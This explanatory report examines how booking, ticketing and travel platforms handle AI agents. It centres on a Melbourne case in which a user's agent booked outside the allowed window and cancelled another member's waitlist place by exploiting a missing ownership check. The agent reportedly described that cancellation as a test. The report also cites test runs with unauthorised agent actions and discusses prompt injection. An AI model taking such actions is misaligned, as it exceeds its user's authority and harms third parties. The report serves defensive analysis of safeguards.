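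Identifying the user is harder when many people share one cloud agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper published on 5 November, argues that websites can no longer see who is behind an agent and have to bear the consequences when something goes wrong. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes the company's interim answer, a "Hashed User ID", which is a code that stands for one user's account with the agent vendor. A site can use it to act against an abusive user without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. Cloudflare also announced a coalition to take this work to standards bodies, but didn't name the members.

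Personhood credentials would prove less about the user. Adler and colleagues proposed them in 2024 to let people prove they are real without revealing who they are. Each issuer would give a person only one credential, which the holder could use to vouch for an agent. A ticket seller could then count people instead of accounts, making it much harder for a reseller to pose as thousands of customers. The gym would gain little, because Bird was a real person with a single account.

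The payment companies focus on whether an agent has permission to spend. Rijo explains that Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay use the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Visa adds information that helps a shop recognise the customer and tells it whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. Mastercard registers agents and gives them a substitute card number that works within limits the cardholder sets.

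Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records the user's permission in a signed "mandate". In one of Google's examples, a user asks an agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale, and signs the mandate in advance with a price limit and other conditions. The companies handling the payment can check the purchase against the mandate. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets agents use a shop's checkout directly. The agent pays with a token that works only at one seller and up to a set amount.

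South and colleagues tried to answer all three questions in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They extended the technology behind "sign in with" buttons so that a site receives one token identifying the user, another identifying the agent, and a third recording what the user delegated to the agent.

| Proposal | Company behind the agent | User | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
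| Web Bot Auth | Yes, if the site knows the address | No | No |
| IDs for AI systems | Yes, down to one running instance | Only if the attached information includes it | Only if the attached information includes it |
| Cloudflare's Hashed User ID | Used alongside the agent's identity | A code for one account | No |
| Personhood credentials | No | A real person, without a name | No |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Helps the shop recognise the customer | Whether it is browsing or paying |
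| Mastercard Agent Pay | Yes | The cardholder | Spending limits |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | Not its main purpose | The person who signs the mandate | Conditions of the purchase |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Yes, to participating shops | Details supplied at checkout | Seller and maximum amount |
| Authenticated delegation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify and authorise them. The paper focused on agents that organisations use for their own work, so it is more useful to a company's IT department than to a restaurant deciding whether to accept a stranger's agent.

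All these permissions come from the user, who can only pass on rights that she has. Bird could authorise his agent to cancel his own classes, but not anyone else's. If the agent had carried a credential limited to his bookings, the gym's server could have compared it with the reservation and refused to cancel the stranger's booking. But the server apparently never checked whether the reservation belonged to Bird's account, and the gym could have added that check more easily than one on the agent's credential.

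Payments are different because a card network can enforce a spending limit at every shop, even if the shop's software is badly written. But cancelling a place on a waiting list costs nothing, so it would never go through the card network.

### Who decides which agents to trust?

Some critics worry that a few infrastructure companies will become the gatekeepers for agents. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a blog post that otherwise approves of the signatures, describes Cloudflare's programme for recognised agents as "centralized and curated". An agent's operator must apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and generate enough traffic. Cloudflare removes inactive agents and restores them when they return. These conditions are easy for a large vendor to meet but could shut out a new agent with a few hundred users.

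Defenders of the protocol can answer that nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to publish a key. Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that an agent and a website need no prior relationship, and SeatGeek checks OpenAI's signatures with its own software. The IETF's charter also tells the working group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". But a standards body can't decide whose list a small platform will use. If most booking sites accept whatever agents their security company recommends, publishing a key won't help an agent that isn't on the recommended list. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of how companies are using the protocol, but not of the protocol itself. Cloudflare has published a common format for lists of signing agents, which could help if other organisations use it to maintain competing lists.

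The risk of discrimination is harder to address. A site that can recognise each agent can exclude a competitor's agent, or one that saves customers money. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, warn that sites could discriminate against specific bots, including ones that act in the public interest. They propose that bots authenticate themselves without revealing their individual identities.

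Amazon's cloud business helps agents get past other companies' security checks, while Amazon blocks Muse from its own shop and has sued Perplexity. It may have good security reasons for that, but a signature would make the block easier whatever its reasons were. Competition law could forbid some kinds of exclusion, and anonymous credentials could make exclusion technically harder. But anonymity has a serious drawback for bookings, because if an agent cancels a stranger's place, the gym needs to know whose agent it was to report the problem to the right vendor.

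### Does identifying the agent expose its user?

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what agent identification means for the people agents act for. She raised the question after the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, which included a session on tracing what agents do under delegated authority. Signatures make it easy to recognise a visitor, so a signature tied to one person would let websites track that person.

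The current draft mostly avoids this. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, and the IETF group has excluded user authentication from its work. Everyone who uses ChatGPT's cloud browser appears under the same OpenAI address. Cloudflare's public directory entry, *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent*, records only that OpenAI operates the agent and that end users can control it.

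Identifying only an agent's vendor protects users' privacy, but Cloudflare's November paper criticizes it because a site that sees only "OpenAI" must either tolerate an abusive user or block all of OpenAI's customers. A code for each account would solve this, but its effect on privacy depends on whether every website receives the same code. If the vendor sends a different one to each website, a site can suspend a user without learning where else she goes. Sites that receive the same code can combine their records of her.

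Privacy is a weaker objection to signatures for bookings than for general browsing. A gym member has to log in before her agent can book a class, so the gym already knows her name and learns from a signature only that she used an agent and which company supplied it. Someone who sends an agent to read about a medical condition has much more to lose from a code that identifies her account.

### Agents with no company to sign for them

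OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so no company sends its requests or could sign them all. The project could include one private key with the software, but then anyone could copy it. If each user created a key instead, the signature would identify a person, which Meunier and Major advise against. Cloudflare's paper is mainly about agents that run in the cloud and treats local ones separately.

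Pseudonymous keys are a possible compromise. Pauly (2026) asked an IETF group in February whether to adopt a proposal that includes them. The key travels with the request, so the gym could recognise it on each visit without knowing who owned it. But banning a key would accomplish little, because a user can create a new one in moments. For logged-in members, the account is already a better identifier.

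Agents that work inside a customer's own browser are the main obstacle to compulsory identification. A platform must recognise an agent before it can block it or warn its vendor, which is also the security argument for identifying Comet. Loosemore's advice for agents that declare themselves is "No signature, no entry." But he also warns that an agent in a customer's browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. People's browsers don't sign their requests either, so a gym website that rejected every unsigned request would shut out the gym's members.

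The gym would therefore have to identify the undeclared agents among its unsigned visitors before it could demand signatures from them. Meunier and Major caution that a visitor without a signature isn't necessarily automated or trying to hide. The IETF group's work excludes detecting bots that don't take part, so platforms are left with the device and behaviour checks that ticket sellers have used against scalpers for years.

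A legal duty on vendors to sign their agents' requests would be more practical than a rule at each website. Only a few companies run very popular cloud agents, and a regulator could test whether they sign by sending their agents to a website it controls. The duty would not affect somebody running OpenClaw at home, and it might encourage vendors to move their agents onto users' computers, which the Ninth Circuit's reasoning about Comet already gives them a legal reason to do. It could still be worthwhile for cloud agents, but a duty covering all agents would be nearly impossible to enforce.

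### A signed request can still exploit a flaw

Even if Bird's agent had signed every request and carried proof that it was acting for him, the gym's server would still have accepted the cancellation. The gym already knew that the requests came from his account, but its server didn't check who owned the reservation.

SeatGeek's engineers recognised this limit when they began verifying ChatGPT's agent. They warned that a hijacked or badly built agent could send harmful requests under a valid signature, and they kept their rate limits and other defences. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes the same argument about the web's new identity systems, which tell a site who is visiting but not whether to let them in.

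Signatures could make an exploit more likely if a site treats a recognised agent as a safe one. A bot detector might stop an agent like Bird's, but with a valid signature the agent could pass through a firewall that admits verified agents by default. OpenAI encourages some sites to let its signed agent through at sign-in and checkout, where an agent gains the ability to change bookings. A site can follow that advice safely only if its server checks every action as carefully as it would for an unknown visitor.

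Google suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can answer a request first, verify the signature afterwards, and apply any penalty to the sender's later requests. This is reasonable for a request to view opening hours, but not for an irreversible cancellation.

Verification would give the gym a better chance of finding out what happened and doing something about it. The gym could search its logs for the vendor's signature, see whether other members' agents had cancelled strangers' bookings, and send the vendor evidence of the problem. A signed log would also help settle disputes such as the one over when Bird's agent removed the other member. It could support a user who says that the agent, not she, sent the cancellation, although it would not show what she had asked the agent to do. If somebody noticed before the class began, the gym could then give the removed member her place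 back.

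## How are ticketing, travel and restaurant platforms treating agents now?

Several large platforms forbid agents that act without permission but give AI assistants approved ways to connect. In November 2026, United Airlines adopted an unusually broad ban that applies even when the passenger approves every step. Ticketmaster forbids automated access and checks some buyers' identities, but it also sells through ChatGPT. It is changing how it allocates some scarce tickets. The companies mostly cite scalpers, fraud and shared passwords as reasons for their restrictions. By early December, none had announced a change to its systems because of the Melbourne gym case.

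### United's ban

On 11 November, United added AI agents to the prohibited practices in its contract of carriage, the terms every passenger accepts by buying a ticket. The new rule forbids "the use of AI Agents to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else from the airline, including a better seat (Rijo, 2026, *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades*). United put the rule beside its bans on fare tricks such as hidden-city ticketing, in which a passenger books a cheaper ticket to a farther city and gets off at the connection.

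United Airlines has banned AI agents, which it defines to include assistants and AI-enabled browsers that act even semi-autonomously, whether or not the passenger supervises them (Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*). Schlappig, a travel blogger, warns that the ban could also affect tools that search for flights bookable with miles.

It is unclear whether United's contract of carriage lets AI assistants search for flights, because its definition covers searching but its ban covers only booking, changing, servicing and buying. Two travel blogs cited by Rijo reported that an assistant may still show United's flights and prices if the customer completes the purchase. *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that the terms of United's website are stricter. Search engines may still index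 its public pages, but an AI agent needs the airline's written consent, and AI systems may not draw on United's data for their answers. An assistant that looks up a fare on United's site could therefore comply with the contract of carriage but break the website terms.

United can cancel an AI agent's reservation without notice. Its general penalties for breaking ticket rules are harsher and include banning the passenger, revoking elite status and deleting frequent-flyer miles. The clause that sets these penalties lists older fare tricks, not agents, as examples, but Rijo points out that it covers any breach of the rules.

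In its announcement, United (2026) said that sharing a password with a third-party assistant can expose sensitive information, and that the assistant may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend miles. It added that automated actions could violate federal rules, because a human has to confirm at check-in that the bags contain nothing banned, such as explosives. It did not mention scalpers or security flaws. (A passenger may find it odd that United protects his miles from agents with a contract that lets United delete them.)

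United's worry about unintended changes is well founded, since Instinct reportedly cancelled a traveller's flight when asked only to look up the cancellation terms. United's other reasons would support a narrower rule. A passenger can log in herself and let a browser assistant work on the page without giving anyone her password, although the assistant's vendor may still see her account, as Perplexity did through Comet's screenshots. United could also require a person to answer the check-in questions and still let an agent book the flight. One argument for the broad rule is that United can't tell from its servers whether a passenger approved her assistant's actions, so it could hardly enforce an exception for supervised agents.

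Enforcing the broad rule will be difficult too. Smalley (2026) reports in *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* that airlines and banks are struggling to tell customers from their AI assistants. United will probably catch agents that identify themselves or run in a vendor's cloud more easily than agents in a passenger's own browser. A passenger with an openly labelled agent is then more likely to lose her booking than one whose agent looks like Chrome, so vendors have a reason not to sign their agents' requests.

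### Terms at Ticketmaster and Amazon

Ticketmaster's ban is older and shorter than United's. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Automated Purchasing (Anti-Bot Policy)*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the May 2026 version. Without written permission, the terms bar customers from using "any robot, spider, scraper, or other automated means" to access Ticketmaster's services "for any purpose", so even an agent that only checks a concert date breaks them.

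Ticketmaster does not precisely define "automated means", and ConductAtlas suggests that the phrase might cover common browser tools or accessibility software. A blind fan who relies on software to fill in forms would have reason to worry, especially since ConductAtlas found no clear way to appeal a cancelled order. The fan couldn't blame the software either, because Ticketmaster's terms hold account owners responsible for everything done through their accounts, including purchases.

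Live Nation's *Standard Purchase Policy*, which covers Ticketmaster sales, comes closest to addressing flaws. Its examples of system errors include a customer being able to order a ticket before the scheduled sale date, a gap like the imaginary gym's unenforced seven-day limit. The company may cancel such an order whether a person or a malfunction caused the error, and it doesn't have to show that the buyer or the buyer's agent did anything wrong.

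Under the policy, a buyer whose early order the company cancels gets a full refund, while one who exceeds the ticket limit may lose the fees and the account. But the company won't pay for a hotel or flight the buyer has booked in the meantime, so a fan whose agent bought seats too early could lose several hundred dollars without having known about the error.

Cancelling an early order puts the seats back on sale for everyone else. The policy has no comparable remedy for a fan whose ticket is cancelled by someone else's agent. Ticketmaster may never have needed such a remedy, since it presumably checks who owns a ticket before accepting a cancellation.

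Amazon offers a useful comparison from retail. Its terms let agents browse only the public parts of the site and require them to identify themselves, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*. A gym with the same terms would let an agent read the timetable but not log in to book. In March 2026, Cooley advised other websites to explicitly ban agents from customers' accounts and to send warning letters when agents ignored the bans. The Ninth Circuit's August ruling made such letters less useful under hacking law against agents like Comet, but the terms can still support a contract claim.

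### Checking the buyer

A ban on automation doesn't stop resellers who pay people to buy tickets, so Ticketmaster also checks its customers' identities. It sometimes blocks an account from buying until the owner passes a security check run by Persona, an identity-verification company. According to Ticketmaster's Canadian help page, accounts are restricted because of suspicious activity or an incomplete profile. Ticketmaster can request the check by email or during an artist's presale. Owners can still sign in and manage tickets they already have.

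Persona compares a photo ID with a selfie. Ticketmaster tells fans to have the ID ready and be somewhere they can take a photo. A fan under 18 needs a parent or guardian to complete the check.

An agent can't take that selfie for its user. If she has sent it to a presale while she is at work, she could lose the tickets if a check interrupts the purchase. A fan without suitable ID, or with a different name on her profile, has a similar problem even if she buys by hand. Ticketmaster promises in *Fraud Reduction*, a page aimed at event organisers, that real fans will get back into their accounts within minutes. Popular tickets can sell out in less time. The company also says that it deploys most of its protections long before a sale, which should mean it has to stop fewer fans during one.

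Professional resellers face stricter checks. After the FTC's lawsuit, Ticketmaster said it would use Social Security or other taxpayer numbers to enforce its limit of one account per person or broker. Stoddard reports in *Ticketmaster Says It Will Block Ticket Resellers From Making Multiple Accounts* that the company also promised to use AI to cancel scalpers' accounts and to shut down TradeDesk, its inventory tool for resellers. The FTC had alleged that TradeDesk helped scalpers, which Live Nation denied. Taxpayer numbers are a sensible choice because a broker can buy another phone number far more easily than another tax identity.

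The company cites scalpers and fraud as its reasons. Live Nation describes "industrial-scale brokers" with harvesting software as the primary threat to fans, and its president of ticketing, Saumil Mehta, told a conference in April, "We have AI tools; so do the bad guys." In February 2026, Ticketmaster introduced a new mobile ticket to protect fans from fraud. It blocks screenshots and screen recordings, partly to prevent deceptive resale offers, according to Live Nation's *Ticketmaster Advances Ticket Security Efforts With New Mobile Ticket Design* (Ticketmaster, 2026). An agent that works from screenshots of the phone would probably be unable to read the ticket too, but Ticketmaster does not appear to have designed it to block agents.

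### Official ways in for assistants

The companies that forbid unapproved agents are also building apps for approved ones. *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)* (Chambers, 2026), a sceptical blog post by a ticketing consultant, lists several recent launches. StubHub, a resale marketplace, launched an app in ChatGPT in December 2025 and another in Claude in April 2026. SeatGeek launched on ChatGPT in March, and Ticketmaster began working with Google's Gemini in August.

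Many of these announcements promise to help people discover events, a more modest task than buying tickets. Ticketmaster's own ChatGPT app goes further. Pollstar reported that at the April conference, Mehta showed a video of a fan asking for a concert, tapping to choose seats in part of the venue, and tapping again to confirm the purchase. The fan still made the decisions, so the app has much less freedom to act than Muse or OpenClaw.

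Travel and restaurant companies have made similar arrangements. Booking.com and Expedia were among the first companies with apps in ChatGPT when OpenAI opened it to outside services in October 2025. Two months earlier, Google had named OpenTable, Resy and Ticketmaster as partners in a search feature that looks for available tables or tickets, then sends the user to a booking page. Although Resy works with Google, it suspended an Instinct user whose agent had flooded it with requests.

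An official app gives a platform more control over an assistant than it has over software it didn't choose. The platform decides which functions the assistant can use, knows which company to contact if something goes wrong, and can switch off the connection. If StubHub provides only a search function, the assistant can't send a cancellation request through the app. The platform pays to build the app, and people with less popular agents are at a disadvantage because StubHub can negotiate with OpenAI and Anthropic but is unlikely to negotiate with everyone who runs OpenClaw at home.

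Ticketmaster is also building its own agent. Mehta said customers would be able to ask it questions and make requests in the app or on the website, and continue the conversation by text message. Live Nation has proposed outlawing all software that automates ticket buying. Read literally, that proposal would cover Ticketmaster's agent if it ever completed purchases by itself.

### Sales in which speed earns nothing

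Mehta said that one recent sale had raised Ticketmaster's traffic to 150 times its usual level, and that such spikes happen about three times a week. Buyers all arrive at once because arriving first gives them a better chance of getting tickets. Platforms can reduce the rush by no longer allocating tickets in order of arrival, which also removes an agent's speed advantage.

In June 2026, Ticketmaster and Seated, a company that markets artists' tours, introduced waitlists with automatic purchase. Fans who join agree in advance to buy, and the system completes the purchase if a ticket becomes available. Their agents gain nothing by checking the site every three seconds, so the platform avoids that traffic. But fans have to commit their money before they know whether they will get a seat, which is harder for those who need to arrange a babysitter or time off work.

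A lottery also makes speed irrelevant, because the seller draws buyers at random after entries close. It works only if each person enters once, so the seller would be wise to check identities too, given Wiseguy's success in the Yankees lottery. Fans who would have waited in line for hours lose that advantage.

Scalpers also have less reason to buy quickly if they can't resell at a profit. Live Nation's *Ticketmaster Expands Face Value Ticket Resale with CashorTrade* announced that fans could resell verified Ticketmaster tickets at face value or below on CashorTrade, a fan-to-fan marketplace. This gives fans another place to sell spare tickets, but scalpers can still use other marketplaces unless the artist restricts transfers.

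Changing the rules of a sale can change how people attack it. In an older blog post, Ticketmaster wrote that Verified Fan had stopped bots from winning by being faster than humans, so scalpers had begun using bots to attack the system. Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026) reports that bots are still disrupting sales and delaying presales, and have now contributed to cancelled concerts.

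An agent could do the same without any hostile intent. When speed no longer helps, an agent told to get a place has to wait or change its user's position in the line. Bird's agent removed the person at the top of a waiting list. A fairer way of allocating places therefore depends on the server protecting the list.

### Whose customer is it?

Many critics suspect that platforms exclude agents to protect their profits. View from the Wing, the travel blog that broke the United story, attributed the airline's ban to chief executive Scott Kirby's dislike of another middleman. United has a commercial motive, because an assistant can compare every airline's fares, ignore the advertisements and decline the extra legroom. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) names Meta's Muse and OpenAI's rival agent, Dots, among the agents that consumers are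 turning to. If travellers start every trip by asking one of them, United becomes one of many suppliers on another company's platform.

United's behaviour partly supports the critics. In its announcement, United praised its own "award-winning" app before describing the dangers of using anyone else's software, and its ban also covers bookings made through travel agencies and aggregators. Ticketmaster has been more open about its commercial aims. Mehta said the company wanted people using chatbots to "find Ticketmaster listings first".

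Platforms that exclude agents cite security and customer service, and both concerns are real. None has said that it is protecting advertising or sales of extras. When an agent books the wrong flight, the passenger usually calls the airline. United has promised to add advice to its website on where to get help after an agent does something unintended, so its staff may have to deal with mistakes by software that United did not choose and can't inspect.

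Bank of America's position also suggests that security is more than an excuse. Smalley reports that the week before United's announcement, the bank warned its customers never to share user IDs and passwords with agents. A bank has less to lose than an airline when a customer skips its offers. But United's ban goes further than the bank's warning, because it also covers assistants that never receive a password.

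A platform could address the suspicion by publishing security conditions and admitting any agent that met them, including a competitor's. United forbids only "unauthorized" third-party agents, which would allow such a scheme, but it doesn't say in its announcement how an agent could get authorisation. Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-verification company Trua, told Smalley that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable" and argued for verified identity tokens. His company would benefit from wider identity checks, but he is probably right that the number of agents will keep growing.

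The competition argument is stronger against Ticketmaster than against United. A traveller who wants to use an agent can often fly with another airline, while a fan may have nowhere else to buy an original ticket to a particular concert. If Ticketmaster admits a few large assistants and excludes the rest, it could determine which agents are useful for buying concert tickets.

### Nobody has announced a fix because of Melbourne

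The public doesn't know whether the gym's software provider has repaired its server. It may well have done so quietly. Other booking companies may also have checked their systems after reading the story, but none has announced it.

The closest thing to a public response came from The RealReal, which promised stronger bot defences after The Verge's test, although no agent had found a flaw there on its own. Better bot detection might stop Muse from renewing the holds, but a person could still renew them by hand.

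The measures that platforms have adopted would have done little for the person at the top of the Melbourne waiting list.

| Response | Who bears most of the cost | Likely effect on an agent like Bird's |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid agents | Customers who use agents openly | The gym could close his account afterwards, but its server would still accept the cancellation |
| Verify the buyer | Resellers, and fans without suitable ID | None, because he was a real member |
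| Offer an official app | The platform, and users of agents it has not approved | Could prevent the cancellation if the app had no such function and the agent could not use the ordinary API |
| Change the allocation | Scalpers, and fans who must commit early or rely on luck | Could make early booking pointless, but would not protect a place on a waiting list |

### Small businesses that rent their booking system

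Ticketmaster controls its own servers and can hire Persona, negotiate with OpenAI and rewrite its terms. A gym or small restaurant usually rents its booking software. The owner can choose class times and perhaps set the booking window, but can't inspect or change the code that is supposed to enforce those settings.

Gupta (2026) wrote in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, an article in an Australian business magazine, that many small businesses share the security gap the case exposed. That is plausible, though nobody has counted them. One software maker may serve hundreds of gyms, so a single missing check could expose all of their members until the company fixes it.

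The gym could still copy some of what the large platforms do. It could ban agents in its membership contract in an afternoon, but it would have trouble recognising an agent. It hardly needs selfie checks, because the staff already know the members. It would need its software supplier's help to connect officially to AI assistants or to run a lottery for the most popular class. blooloop's *How Gateway Ticketing Systems is putting live ticket inventory into agentic commerce* (2026) describes one supplier building such a connection. Gateway makes ticketing software for visitor attractions, and its new product gives AI platforms the attractions' current prices and availability. An attraction that could never negotiate with an AI company by itself can reach customers this way, but it depends on Gateway to decide what a visiting agent may do.

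The software supplier sells to the gym, so a gym customer who loses a place can complain only to the gym. The gym then has to persuade the supplier that one missing reservation points to a fault in the software. The supplier has the logs that could prove it, but also an obvious reason not to publicise the result. The ABC did not name the company behind the Melbourne system, so a gym owner who reads about the case can't tell whether her own software was involved unless she asks her supplier and it answers honestly.

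## Which safeguards would stop an agent from using a flaw?

Two checks on the gym's server would have stopped what Bird's agent reportedly did in Melbourne. One would reject bookings for classes outside the booking window, and the other would reject cancellations from any account that doesn't own the reservation. Both work whether the request comes from an agent, a script or a person. Safeguards on the agent's side could protect customers of unrepaired platforms, but most of them depend on a model's judgement or a user's attention, which are both unreliable.

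### Checks on the server

The gym's software lacked an authorisation check only for cancellations, so the programmers seem to have known how to write one but left it out of that function.

Programmers can easily forget a permission check when every function stays open until somebody closes it, and members have no reason to complain about the missing check. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its US partners recommend software that refuses every request unless a rule allows it. If a programmer then forgets the rule for cancellations, the cancel button works for nobody, members complain on the first morning, and the programmer fixes it.

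OWASP ranks missing ownership checks, which it calls broken object-level authorisation, first among API security risks. It published the current list in 2023, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*. SecurityWeek's report on the list mistakenly uses "authentication" instead of "authorisation", and the difference matters in the Melbourne case. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice about the gym advised online services to adopt "appropriate authentication processes" for users. But Bird's account was genuine, so a longer password or a code sent to his phone would have changed nothing.

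Refusing by default would not enforce the booking window either, because a member has permission to book a class in his own name. The server needs a separate rule about dates, and someone has to tell the programmers that the rule exists. Gyms keep some of their rules in the calendar, while the receptionist just remembers others. It also helps to store each rule in one place that both the page and the server use. Otherwise, a gym that extends its window from seven days to ten may update the page but not the server, or the server but not the page.

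The Australian Cyber Security Centre also suggests replacing guessable record numbers with long random ones, though it warns against relying on them for security. The agent had the removed member's identifier even though that identifier, as printed by The Next Web, already looked random.

### Alerts and undo

The same advisory recommends that organisations log tampering attempts and send alerts about them. It associates certain refusals with people probing a system for records. Bird's agent reported that the server returned this kind of refusal when it tried to act for another member, so the gym's log may contain a clear sign of those attempts. An alert could have prompted the software company to check the account's other activity.

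An alert for when one member cancels another's place is harder to set up. The software would have to check whether the account making the request owns the booking, and a programmer who thought of that check would have used it to refuse the request. Alerts are more useful for rules that nobody remembered to enforce. For example, a weekly list of unusual bookings would show the receptionist a class booked forty days ahead when everyone else books within seven.

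Reversing a cancellation is simple if the server marks the reservation as cancelled but keeps its position and time. Staff can then put the member back at the top of the list. The gym could also message members who lose their places, since they have to know about the loss to ask for the place back. The Next Web found no sign that anyone had contacted the person removed in Melbourne. Neither measure helps once the class has started.

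### Finding the missing check first

Ordinary scanning tools often miss this kind of flaw, because a request to cancel a stranger's booking looks much like a request to cancel one's own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that some tools can't detect it and others need special configuration. CPO Magazine reports that testers found broken access control, the wider category that includes this flaw, in 3.73% of the web applications used for OWASP's 2025 ranking. The true share is probably higher, since the tests miss some cases.

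AI code review may do better, because a language model can take into account what the code is supposed to do. In its cyber defence guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says that AI can find flaws in business logic that pattern-based scanners miss. However, its example is an invented company, and the flaw is unchecked input rather than a missing ownership check. In an April notice, the Directorate (2026) cites a real result from Mozilla, which reported that Claude Mythos had identified 271 vulnerabilities fixed in a single Firefox release. That is impressive, but a browser doesn't need the ownership checks that a booking site does, such as whether a gym member may cancel a particular class.

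In the Melbourne case, an agent reportedly found both flaws while running an errand. This is some evidence that agents can find such flaws, and Aikido's test on an imitation gym site supports it. A software maker would probably learn something by running such an agent on a private copy of its own system, filled with invented members, before any customer's agent arrives. No public study seems to have measured how many missing ownership checks AI review finds or overlooks in real booking software. The Directorate also points out that finding vulnerabilities does not improve security unless somebody fixes them.

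A gym that rents its software can do little of this, and few gyms will test the software themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says that customers of online software may consider testing it if they have the resources, but that tests can disrupt the provider's service and customers should ask a lawyer first.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), a single page published a month before the gym story, advises small firms to make a person or provider responsible for the security of their websites. They should then ask whether the software receives updates and whether the provider could restore a recent backup after an attack. These are sensible questions, but neither would have uncovered the Melbourne flaw. An update can't fix a missing check until the software's maker knows about it. Restoring a backup to recover one place on a waiting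 list would also erase every booking made since the backup.

Gupta proposes a better question for the supplier: what checks separate one customer's account from another's? Men's Fitness adds questions about audit logs, alerts and whether unauthorised changes can be reversed. A gym owner can't verify the answers, but a supplier that has none probably hasn't looked into the problem.

The supplier can protect every gym that uses its software by adding one check. People who build their own booking sites are harder to help. A commenter on Schneier's blog described a family friend with no background in software who is building a website to manage rentals of his holiday home. The commenter expects such home-made software to become more common and to go without security updates.

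### Training and instructions

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends in its guidance on agents that developers test for specification gaming and train agents in simulated environments, where they can learn the consequences of an action without harming anyone. In a simulation of a gym's booking site, developers could penalise an agent for getting its user a place in a way that disadvantages another member. Such training may already have improved newer models, as Steinberger says, but agents still overstep in tests. Britain's AI Security Institute logged 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs, according to The Next Web.

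A model can refuse only what it recognises as wrong. It can easily recognise that a reservation belongs to someone else, but it is likely to miss a limit that appears only on the booking page if it never loads that page.

Users can add their own instructions. The Next Web reports that Graham Barlow of TechRadar now ends every agent prompt by telling the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before taking any irreversible action. The Directorate also recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules. Such a rule is easy to add and might well have saved the stranger's place, but it works only if the agent follows it, and the Directorate warns that agents may bypass even the instructions built into a system. Andrew Kay of Illumio told Information Age that security can no longer depend "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate".

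### Limits outside the model

Separate software can restrict what an agent does, whatever the model decides. The Directorate's principle is to give an agent only the access its task requires. One of its examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only its user's.

Bird's agent needed to read the timetable, book classes and join waiting lists. A program between the agent and the gym's site could have allowed those actions and blocked every cancellation. This would have prevented the removal even though nobody knew about the flaw, but not the early booking, because the agent had to be able to book classes. Arcade, a startup, sells this kind of program, which checks each request against the user's permissions.

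A stricter limit would let the agent use only the buttons on the booking page and prevent it from sending its own requests. If the page greyed out later dates and showed members only their own bookings, the agent would probably have done neither thing. This limit would make the agent slower, and it may get stuck whenever the gym redesigns its page.

Someone also has to write these limits for each platform. A gym login normally gives an agent all of the member's rights, and few people will list which ones it needs before sending it to book a spin class. Agent vendors could supply defaults for the largest booking systems. For a small local gym, the agent would have to rely on a general rule, such as no cancellations without approval.

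### Asking the user first

The Directorate's August notice recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where other users may be involved. Its longer guidance adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In the Melbourne case, for example, the agent described the cancellation as a test, so it might not have thought approval was necessary.

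Vendors already bar agents from some actions, but their lists do not fit bookings very well. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, which covers an agent that works in the user's browser, forbids making purchases and creating accounts, which rules out buying concert tickets. It also forbids permanent deletions, such as those of emails, files and messages, but it does not list cancelling a reservation or anything involving another customer's records.

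Most published protections address a different danger. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* calls the biggest risk prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email to make the agent misbehave. Anthropic reports that such attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in its own tests, but that result doesn't apply to the gym case, where nobody attacked the agent. On the same page, Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything the agent does in the browser, including whether it obeys websites' terms.

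Permission prompts also stop working as a safeguard when they are too frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's programming agent, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accept 97% of that agent's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure on its own is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention.

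Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, reports that human testers in an Anthropic experiment caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before it starts work. Some may have wanted a different approach, but the higher rejection rate suggests that people do read plans.

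A booking agent should therefore ask rarely, and state who will lose something when it does. Bird might have tapped "yes" to a prompt about modifying a reservation, but he would probably have hesitated over "Remove another member from the waiting list?", since he was alarmed to learn that the agent had done it.

Automatic screening could catch some of what users miss. In an earlier Anthropic test, the screen missed 17% of 52 "over-eager" actions and wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary requests, according to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* Over-eager actions resemble the Melbourne removal more than deliberate attacks do. Because the test included only 52 over-eager actions, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These figures come from programming work and from a company that sells the agent, so they are weak evidence about gym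 bookings.

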